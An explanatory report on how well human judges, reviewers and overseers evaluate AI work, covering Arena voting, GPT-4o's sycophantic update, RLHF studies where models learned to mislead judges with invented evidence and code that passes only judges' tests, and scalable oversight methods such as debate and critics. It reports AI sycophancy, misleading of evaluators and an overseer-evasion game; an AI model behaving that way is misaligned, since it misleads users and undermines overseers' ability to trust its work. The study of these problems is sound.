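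In the published battles, the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena then tested the downloadable model, which ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (AI News). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, January 2026).

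The fall in rank shows that the score of 1,417 was a poor guide to the model developers could use. Meta may have improved the experimental version's answers in ways other than style, so the fall doesn't prove that style alone earned the score. Experts could check the facts in the published battles to find out how often voters chose a charming answer over a more accurate one.

### An update that users liked at first

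Three weeks later OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's hidden instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

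The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, including some to the chatbot's memory of past conversations, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Before launching the new model, OpenAI tested it with a small group of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. The automated test results also looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

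By the Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. One possible reason for the change is that flattery that is pleasant in a single answer becomes tiresome or worrying by the tenth. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Arena's voters usually see one short exchange, so they are in much the same position as someone pressing a thumbs-up button. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

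### Did training teach models to fool their judges?

Flattery is easy to recognise once someone points it out. Training on human verdicts may also cause a more serious problem by making mistakes harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using tasks with known right answers.

In the reading task, a small model, Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, another small model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test in a hidden set that averaged 34 tests.

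The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward model built from earlier judges' verdicts on similar arguments and the other using one built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts to build a reward model for programming. A trial had shown that people check a program with about 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests in the set.

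Then people judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For reading, the researchers hired 35 experienced native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per question and could run the code. Each task had 250 questions, and judges earned more for correct verdicts.

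| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judges' verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely made the models' work more correct, yet judges approved more of it. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in approval in that column can't come from better answers. Judges put no less effort into checking the trained models' work. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and took slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained one's.

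After training, the reading model contradicted itself less and invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, including statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version passed 26.8% of the hidden tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%. But the trained model's version passed every test the judges thought of, while the untrained model's failed the first one.

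Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

The reading judges had three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of the passage at an ordinary speed. Even before training, their error rate was not far below the 50% expected from guessing. The result applies to people who can't check most of the evidence, and it may not hold for judges with more time.

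### A bug in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper. During training, the program cut each passage to about a tenth of its usual length. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The language model being trained could therefore raise its reward mainly by becoming more persuasive.

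Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-based reward and the original faults, and got the original result. Then they switched to a newer model with room for the whole passage, had it reason before answering, and gave the reward model the passage too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the full passages.

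Wen and colleagues said the missing information was part of the design, because real judges are short of time and can't check everything either. But their paper doesn't mention the shortened passages, and it presents the method as standard practice. A developer who wanted correct answers would normally let the model read the question's source.

The new experiment covers only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the part with human judges. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has rerun that task without those limits.

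The human results are still a warning about a particular situation, because people did approve many more wrong answers from the trained models, whatever had made the models persuasive. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary training produces this effect by default. Training for approval improved the work when the reward could depend on the evidence, but improved only the argument when it couldn't. Developers who ask people to judge work they can't check are closer to the second case, even if their code has no bugs.

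Another test suggests that approval and misleading language can still rise together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating after training on feedback, 48% more than before. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The experiment didn't measure whether this language led people to make worse decisions.

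### How much real quality do votes still capture?

Style probably doesn't decide most votes, so they can still be useful. When LMSYS corrected its overall ranking for length and formatting, 14 of the 20 models it listed moved by three places or fewer, and the leader stayed first. Style mattered most in the middle of the ranking, where scores are so close that a small advantage can move a model past several others.

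In a draft paper on demand for language models, Caoui, of the University of Toronto, estimates that improvements in the models' intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain as the models changed, and for 71% in coding. The higher figure for coding makes sense because users can run a program to see whether it works, but can't as easily check an appealing explanation of a historical event.

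These figures don't show how much of the lost signal a correction recovers, because LMSYS compared its adjusted ranking with the original one, not with an independent measure of which answers were correct. Correcting for sampling has a clearer benefit, since fresh votes remove the part of a score that came from picking a version that scored well by luck. But fresh votes can't remove the effect of a preference for long or flattering answers, because the new voters are likely to share it.

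## Do panels' verdicts agree with later tests of the work?

New voters are likely to share the old voters' tastes, so a better way to check a panel's verdict is a test that doesn't depend on another quick vote. Researchers can carry out an idea that reviewers liked, follow a piece of code after a project adopts it, or have a computer check every step of a proof. If the result contradicts the verdict, the panel may have been too lenient or too strict, or the test and the panel may have measured different things.

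### Research ideas before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 natural language processing researchers each wrote a research proposal, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same seven topics. The agent produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote all the human and AI proposals in one style to hide who had written them. Seventy-nine experts, nearly all of whom had reviewed for major conferences or journals, wrote 298 blind reviews of the proposals.

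The experts gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. They rated the AI's ideas slightly less feasible, though that difference could be due to chance. Their overall scores correlated only weakly with feasibility (0.10), compared with 0.85 for excitement.

The human ideas weren't the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the ten days they had for the task, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared the ideas the AI ranked highest from a large pool with fairly ordinary human ideas.

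In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas from the first study. Each chose preferred topics and then received a random idea, without learning whether a person or the AI had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. A panel of 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code. The table shows the average scores for the same ideas before and after they were carried out.

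| | Human ideas (19), before and after | AI ideas (24), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas finished ahead, but with only 43 projects, their lead could be due to chance. The lead becomes significant on most measures if every review is treated as independent, which is hard to justify when each project had four or five reviews. There is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

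Luck in the first reviews may explain some of the fall. The 24 AI ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49. If both differences arose because the reviewers happened to be generous or harsh, a new panel would have scored the two groups about 0.8 points closer together without seeing any experiments. The actual shift was 1.83 points, so luck could explain less than half of it.

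The written comments suggest an explanation for the rest. Many of the first reviewers assumed the method would work. One predicted a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". The later reviewers could see whether the experiments had succeeded. They also noticed high computing costs and missing comparisons with earlier methods, problems the first panel had almost entirely overlooked.

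Six of the AI ideas also included studies with human participants, such as native speakers rating a model's answers in their own language. The researchers replaced these with automatic scoring to save time and money. One reviewer had found one of the planned studies exciting, and a later reviewer criticised its absence. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the remaining AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

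The first panel was therefore too lenient, mainly towards the AI's ideas. The agent's method of ranking ideas may have contributed. It was chosen because it could predict which of two conference submissions reviewers had accepted, so it favoured proposals that looked acceptable. Picking the top-ranked ideas was likely to select some that looked better than they were, as can happen when a company enters many versions of a chatbot on Arena and publishes only the top scorer.

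Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the ideas that most excited reviewers at first tended to do worse. But even perfect experiments couldn't have produced a strong correlation, because the reviewers disagreed with each other.

### Two committees, the same papers

Si and colleagues measured that disagreement by splitting the first panel's reviewers at random and checking whether the two halves agreed about which ideas were in the best and worst quarters. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same measure gave 66.0% for finished papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI, and 71.9% for papers about language models at another conference, ICLR 2024. Having results to read probably helps reviewers agree. Each idea also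 had only two to four reviewers, so a "half" was often one person.

The NeurIPS figure comes from an experiment in which two committees reviewed the same papers without seeing each other's decisions. The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers (26%) in 2014, and about 203 of 882 (23%) when the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers. Random decisions at that rate would have produced disagreement about 35% of the time, so the kappa for 2021 is about 0.34. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

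Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later looked up how often other researchers had cited that year's submissions. Among the accepted papers, the reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure attention, though, and a sound paper on an unfashionable subject may get few of them.

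Given these experiments, one acceptance proves little about an AI-written paper. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to an ICLR workshop, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One of the three scored well enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

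Sakana says such workshops typically accept 60–70% of submissions. At that rate, three papers of average appeal would have a 94–97% chance of at least one acceptance and would average about two, so the AI's papers did no better than ordinary ones. Sakana's staff had also picked the three from a larger batch. Si and colleagues criticise sending "cherry-picked examples" to peer review for this reason.

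Sakana's researchers then reviewed the papers more strictly themselves. They found citation errors, including one that credited a standard type of neural network to a 2016 textbook instead of its inventors, and decided that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The workshop's reviewers weren't necessarily too lenient, because workshops have a lower standard and this one had asked for papers about ideas that failed.

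Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organised in October 2025, required an AI to be the lead author of every paper. AI models reviewed the submissions, human experts assessed the most promising, and the conference accepted 48 of more than 300. It had no human-led papers for comparison, so the acceptance rate can't show whether the experts judged AI work more kindly or more harshly than they would have judged human work. A stronger test would be to send a random sample of AI papers and human papers to two committees, then have other researchers try to reproduce the results of both kinds of paper.

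### Code that had already passed its tests

Software can be evaluated in the opposite order, with an automated test first and a panel afterwards. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI's fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real project, a fix must also satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the code.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 fixes by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier. They weren't told who had written each fix.

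The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human fixes and, by a rough calculation from METR's figures, about 37% of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. METR treats 68% as the best score anyone could expect from these judges, and on that scale about half of the AI's passing fixes were good enough.

The 68% is based on only 47 human fixes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR leaves out of its confidence intervals. With that margin included, the adjusted figure could be anywhere from about 46% to 68%. The AI fixes fall short across that whole range, but by an uncertain amount. METR also found signs that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than the test scores, but that result depends on which models are included.

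The maintainers rejected fixes for three main reasons. Some fixes didn't solve the reported problem, and some broke other parts of the program. The tests had missed these faults, and a programmer could confirm each one by writing a better test. Other fixes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to measure.

The panel was probably also too strict about details. The maintainers rejected a third of the human fixes that their own projects had once accepted, but they judged about 85% of the human fixes to be at least four fifths of the way to acceptance. In ordinary work, a maintainer would send a nearly acceptable fix back with comments, and the programmer would correct it. The AI models had one attempt and no comments, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of passing review.

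The tests rarely rejected valid fixes. Maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, across 27 problems, and found only one problem on which the tests had rejected a valid solution.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and AI code has improved since. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building text terminals, and estimates that about 80% of the changes people now propose to it involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) writes that over the past year the fixes went from wrong or superficial to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". This is one maintainer's impression of one project, but it is a reason not to apply METR's percentages to current models.

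### What happens after a maintainer says yes

Researchers can test maintainers' approvals by counting how often accepted code later needs repair. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 accepted changes that five AI coding agents had made to popular open-source projects, and compared them with 5,044 human changes to the same projects in the same period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. For example, if 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would.

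The simplest explanation is that maintainers missed more faults in the AI's code. Another possibility is that people using an agent may fix small faults that a busy human programmer would leave alone, because they can ask for another correction with little effort. This is consistent with the fact that the same agent that wrote the original change also wrote 69.6% of the fixes to AI changes. Counting only the faults that users reported would better distinguish the two explanations.

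Outside an experiment like METR's, maintainers can usually see who proposed a change. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, compared 64 features of 40,214 proposed changes and found that, for both human and AI changes, facts about the submitter had the most influence on whether projects accepted them. Acceptance therefore partly reflects a judgement of the submitter. That could be favouritism, or it could be sensible, since a programmer whose earlier changes worked will probably write another good one.

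Acceptance may also involve less checking than before. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted reviewers' comments in open-source projects for AI research and development. By June 2026, people were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes made with AI as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes without detectable AI use. Cleaner code would need fewer comments, but unless the code has become that much cleaner, an approval in 2026 is weaker evidence of quality than one in 2024.

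### Proofs that experts had accepted

Mathematics has an unusually strict later test. Expert referees read a proof before a journal publishes it, and other mathematicians may then rely on it for decades. A proof assistant such as Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification is a complete list of them. About a hundred mathematicians had proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, rewrote the proof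 in 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains that the project followed the original, "first-generation" proof, so it also tested arguments that experts had long accepted.

According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), most of the errors were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and conditions an author forgot to state. But in 34 places the team had to depart more seriously from the published argument. The largest problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that no simple group is missing from the list. Its 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples, as Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026). The theorem is still true, and Axiom gave a new proof.

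The experts had therefore been right about the theorem but too lenient about the proof. Other recent projects have found the same pattern. *EconCSLib* (2026), a library of computer-checked results in economics and computation, reports small errors, unstated assumptions and true theorems with incorrect proofs, but so far no fatal mistake in a published paper.

Luck probably doesn't explain why so many theorems with faulty proofs turned out to be true. Mathematicians usually have other reasons to believe a theorem, such as worked examples and agreement with related results, and if many people used a false theorem, it would eventually contradict something. The classification had this protection because so much other work depends on it. An obscure theorem that nobody has used since publication might be more likely to be false.

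*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) also shows how hard it is for people to check a precise statement. Its translators put the main results of 50 papers from a leading journal into Lean by hand, reviewed the translations, and then had AI models look for mistakes. In seven cases, the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. In another eleven, the translators had made a mistake that their own review missed.

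Such mistakes matter because Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. Computer checking can replace a referee's check of the proof's steps, but someone still has to read the statement being proved.

### What makes a verdict predictive?

Judges did best when the fault was visible in the work itself. The human fixes in METR's sample changed an average of about 17 lines, so a maintainer could read a typical fix in full and compare it with the reported problem. NeurIPS scores predicted citations only for rejected papers, perhaps because a reviewer can spot a serious flaw by reading a paper but can't tell how useful other people will find a good one.

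Keeping the work short doesn't ensure that a panel's verdict will agree with later tests. The research proposals averaged only 900 to 1,200 words, and the experts spent about half an hour on each review, but they couldn't have learned how an experiment would turn out by rereading the proposal. A verdict on a plan is a forecast, and so is part of a verdict on a finished product, such as the professional documents in GDPval, if the product's value depends on what a client later does with it.

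When a work is very long, all the evidence may be available but nobody reads it closely enough. Any specialist could have read the false assertion in the 1986 proof at any time in forty years. Splitting the work among more judges helps only if each part can be checked separately, but an error may lie in how one article uses a result from another.

Judges also need to find out when they were wrong. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust when the situation offers reliable clues and the expert has had a chance to learn them through practice and feedback. Maintainers get some feedback, because bad changes tend to lead to bug reports. Conference reviewers seldom learn what became of a paper they rejected, and most rejected research proposals never become experiments.

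That difference fits the results, but software fixes and research proposals differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much feedback contributes. A more direct test could use the 43 completed projects. One group of reviewers would read half of the proposals with their outcomes, another group would read the same proposals without the outcomes, and both would then predict how the remaining projects turned out. With about twenty projects left to predict, the experiment would detect only a large benefit, but it would take far fewer hours than the thousands researchers have already spent carrying out the ideas.

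## Can people supervise systems whose work they struggle to judge?

Reviewers of a research proposal can learn whether they were right once the experiment is run. A company that trains an AI system on human judgments usually can't wait that long. It needs judgments during training, when people choose the better of two answers and the system learns to produce more answers like the chosen ones, and again before release, when people decide whether the system's work is good enough to use.

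Both decisions can go wrong when the judges can't check the work. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits the judges' choices scores the two answers this far apart:

reward gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of judges who prefer the correct answer. If p is 80%, the correct answer's reward is 1.39 higher than the wrong answer's, and training pushes the system towards correct answers. If the wrong answer is more convincing and p is only 45%, the correct answer's reward is 0.20 lower, and training pushes the system towards wrong answers.

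Rater drift, saturation and lack of expertise damage verdicts in different ways. Asking judges to compare two answers repairs only part of the damage:

| Problem | Effect on the verdict | Does a pairwise comparison help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rater drift | The same work passes one year and fails the next | Yes, if judges have only become harsher or milder; no, if their tastes have changed |
| Saturation | Votes no longer show which system is better | Sometimes, if a rating scale was hiding a difference that people can notice |
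| Lack of expertise | The more convincing answer wins | No |

Comparing two answers also can't settle whether to release a system, because the better answer may still be dangerous. That decision needs an absolute standard, and a frozen reference can show whether judges' standard has shifted. But a reference can't give judges knowledge they lack. Most work on scalable oversight tries to compensate for this, usually by having another AI system help the judge.

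### Testing supervision where experts know the answer

The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that methods for supervising work people can't judge are hard to test, because people can't easily tell whether the methods succeeded. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a way round this problem, known as sandwiching. Researchers pick a task that a model can do better than most people but worse than experts. People without the expertise supervise the model, using any method except asking an expert, until they trust its work. Experts then check how well the supervision worked.

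In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, and doctors could then grade that advice. A method that kept passing such tests might also work where nobody has enough expertise to grade the results.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version run at Anthropic, with an answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions, or 100 questions about long stories with five minutes for each. They could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about ten points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had on their own. Each result rests on only four people, because the researchers left out one participant per task who had outscored the assistant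 without help.

A ten-point gain doesn't have to come from good supervision. Suppose participants know the answers to 40% of the questions and accept the model's answer to the rest, and the model is right 75% of the time on both kinds. Their score will be:

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.85

The participants beat the model by ten points without checking anything it wrote. The same strategy would gain only two points if the model improved to 95%, and nothing if the model could correctly answer every question the participants can.

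In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found signs of this strategy. On the exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. But people probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so this doesn't prove that they used the strategy.

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that most participants would know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions and could question a model that had been right about three of the four. They scored 55% unaided and 71% after the conversation, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both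 options. This made no significant difference overall but helped on the questions the model had got wrong.

The second experiment allowed far more time: 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and searched the web for about 20 minutes per question. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. They scored 73%, and the rest scored 74%.

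Another ten people did the research without AI help and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them beat all 106 freelancers, and two did worse than nearly all of them. GPT-4's answers may have pulled people's scores towards its own 75%, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. Searching the web also made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, even those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Someone who looks up one claim and finds it true may trust the conclusion more, even if the mistake is elsewhere.

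All these questions had fixed answers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends sandwiching to a more open-ended task, in which people without software expertise guide a model as it writes the requirements for a program. Experts then judge how closely the result matches what those people wanted.

### Having a model point out the flaws

A judge may recognise a flaw with help that they would never have found alone. Translation judges recognised mistakes when written rules alerted them to them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of stories and articles. With this help, judges found about 50% more flaws. They were also 50% more likely to find flaws that people had planted to make summaries misleading.

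A critic that finds more flaws doesn't always lead to better verdicts, because it may also report flaws that don't exist. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to review code. These critics found more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. But they also reported some imaginary bugs. People who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so their main contribution seems to have been rejecting false alarms.

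In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured how accurately people and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences written by the chatbot Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, the people were more accurate, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone.

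The researchers then gave nine groups different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Only one kind brought a significant improvement, from 69.3% for unaided individuals to 73.3%. It showed people the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall.

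Evidence and majority voting together raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. The researchers compared these raters with an earlier, unaided group, and some of them could have done the task before, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round, and the evidence no longer helped. Showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Judges' skills, like their standards, can therefore change over time, so an aid that once helped needs to be tested again.

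In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar combination on a wider range of questions, from science exams to spotting deception. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, a majority vote of people 49.9% and the best combination 69.3%. The study was far too small to tell whether the 0.4-point gain over GPT-5-mini alone was real.

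People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have answered only about 78% correctly. The AI's confidence poorly predicted which questions people got right and it got wrong. On the tests of deception, where human oversight matters most, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

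### Debate before a human judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. This could let the person settle a question that is too long to work through.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers. The honest one gives the correct subtotal for each half. The dishonest one must dispute at least one of these subtotals, or its own total won't add up. They then divide the disputed half in the same way. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. This works because the sum splits into parts that the judge can check, but a dispute about whether a policy is wise may never come down to one such fact.

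Early experiments created a gap in knowledge by hiding a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, people who judged debates were significantly more accurate than people in a "consultancy" setup, who questioned a single expert who argued for the correct answer only half the time. More skilled debaters made judges more accurate, but more skilled consultants made them less accurate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, found a similar contrast with AI models as the experts.

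Debate has done less well in other settings. In the Google DeepMind study, people who saw the AI's arguments for both verdicts did no better than people without help, and significantly worse than those who saw only the evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with existing opinions about COVID-19 judged 70.1% of claims correctly after a debate, about ten percentage points more than after consultancy. But among people sceptical of mainstream views, the advantage could have been due to chance.

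In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. They arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a specific question, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

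| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it in a group | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, with a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

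Accuracy rose significantly for the plain debate and for both kinds of voting. But the plain debate group had only about 90 people, so its final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and much of its improvement came from a low starting point. Its nine-point lead over the consultancy group could also be due to chance. Including the people who read a debate before a group discussion gives an accuracy of 61.3% for about 200 judges, which is clearly better than guessing. Debate helped these judges, but they were still wrong nearly 40% of the time.

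Voting helps because independent mistakes partly cancel out. If each of three judges is right with probability p, then:

chance that the majority is right = 3p² − 2p³

If each judge has a 0.60 chance of being right, a majority vote has a 0.65 chance, close to what the voting groups achieved. If each judge's chance is 0.41, roughly the judges' accuracy before the debate, the majority's chance falls to 0.37, so voting makes a misled panel less accurate. Discussion added nothing, since the judges who discussed their answers had already reached 63.0% before they talked to one another.

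Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. A developer who wants to replace human debate judges with a model would have to test that model first.

### Splitting the work into parts

A judge who can't assess a whole report may still be able to check one table in it. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each of its lowest-confidence questions into about nine smaller ones. People answered the smaller questions on which the model's confidence was low, about a fifth of the total, and the model then combined all the answers.

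On factual questions that needed web searches, accuracy was ten points higher than for people working unaided. On questions about long stories, it was 25 points higher, but this gain provides little evidence about human checking because the model passed only 0.5% of the smaller story questions to people. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was nearly 42 points lower, though this figure comes from at most about 15 questions.

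Splitting the task into parts made no difference on three tests of deception. The model divided up the visible subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and did not include a check for whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People can check every part correctly and still miss the problem if none of the parts covers the important question.

Seeing the steps can also make people too distrustful of an AI. Jain and colleagues cite *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) as evidence that step-by-step fact-checking reduces blind trust but may lead people to reject good advice.

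Another way to divide the work is by specialty. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that the heart is fine. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses verdicts that only rule out an answer to estimate how accurate a model is. Suppose every question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that answers wrongly will have picked the excluded option a third of the time, so:

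error rate = 3 × share of the model's answers that experts ruled out

If experts ruled out 10% of the answers, about 30% are wrong. In this example, matching the precision of an estimate based on full answers takes nearly four times as many verdicts. The 30% estimate will also be too low if experts mostly exclude options that no model would choose.

### What happens as the gap in ability grows?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats supervision as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to evade it. AI models play both roles, and each model has a separate rating for each role. The gap between the two players' ratings in this game determines the overseer's chance of success, using the same Elo formula that converts rating gaps on Arena into win rates. An overseer rated 300 points below its opponent succeeds about 15% of the time.

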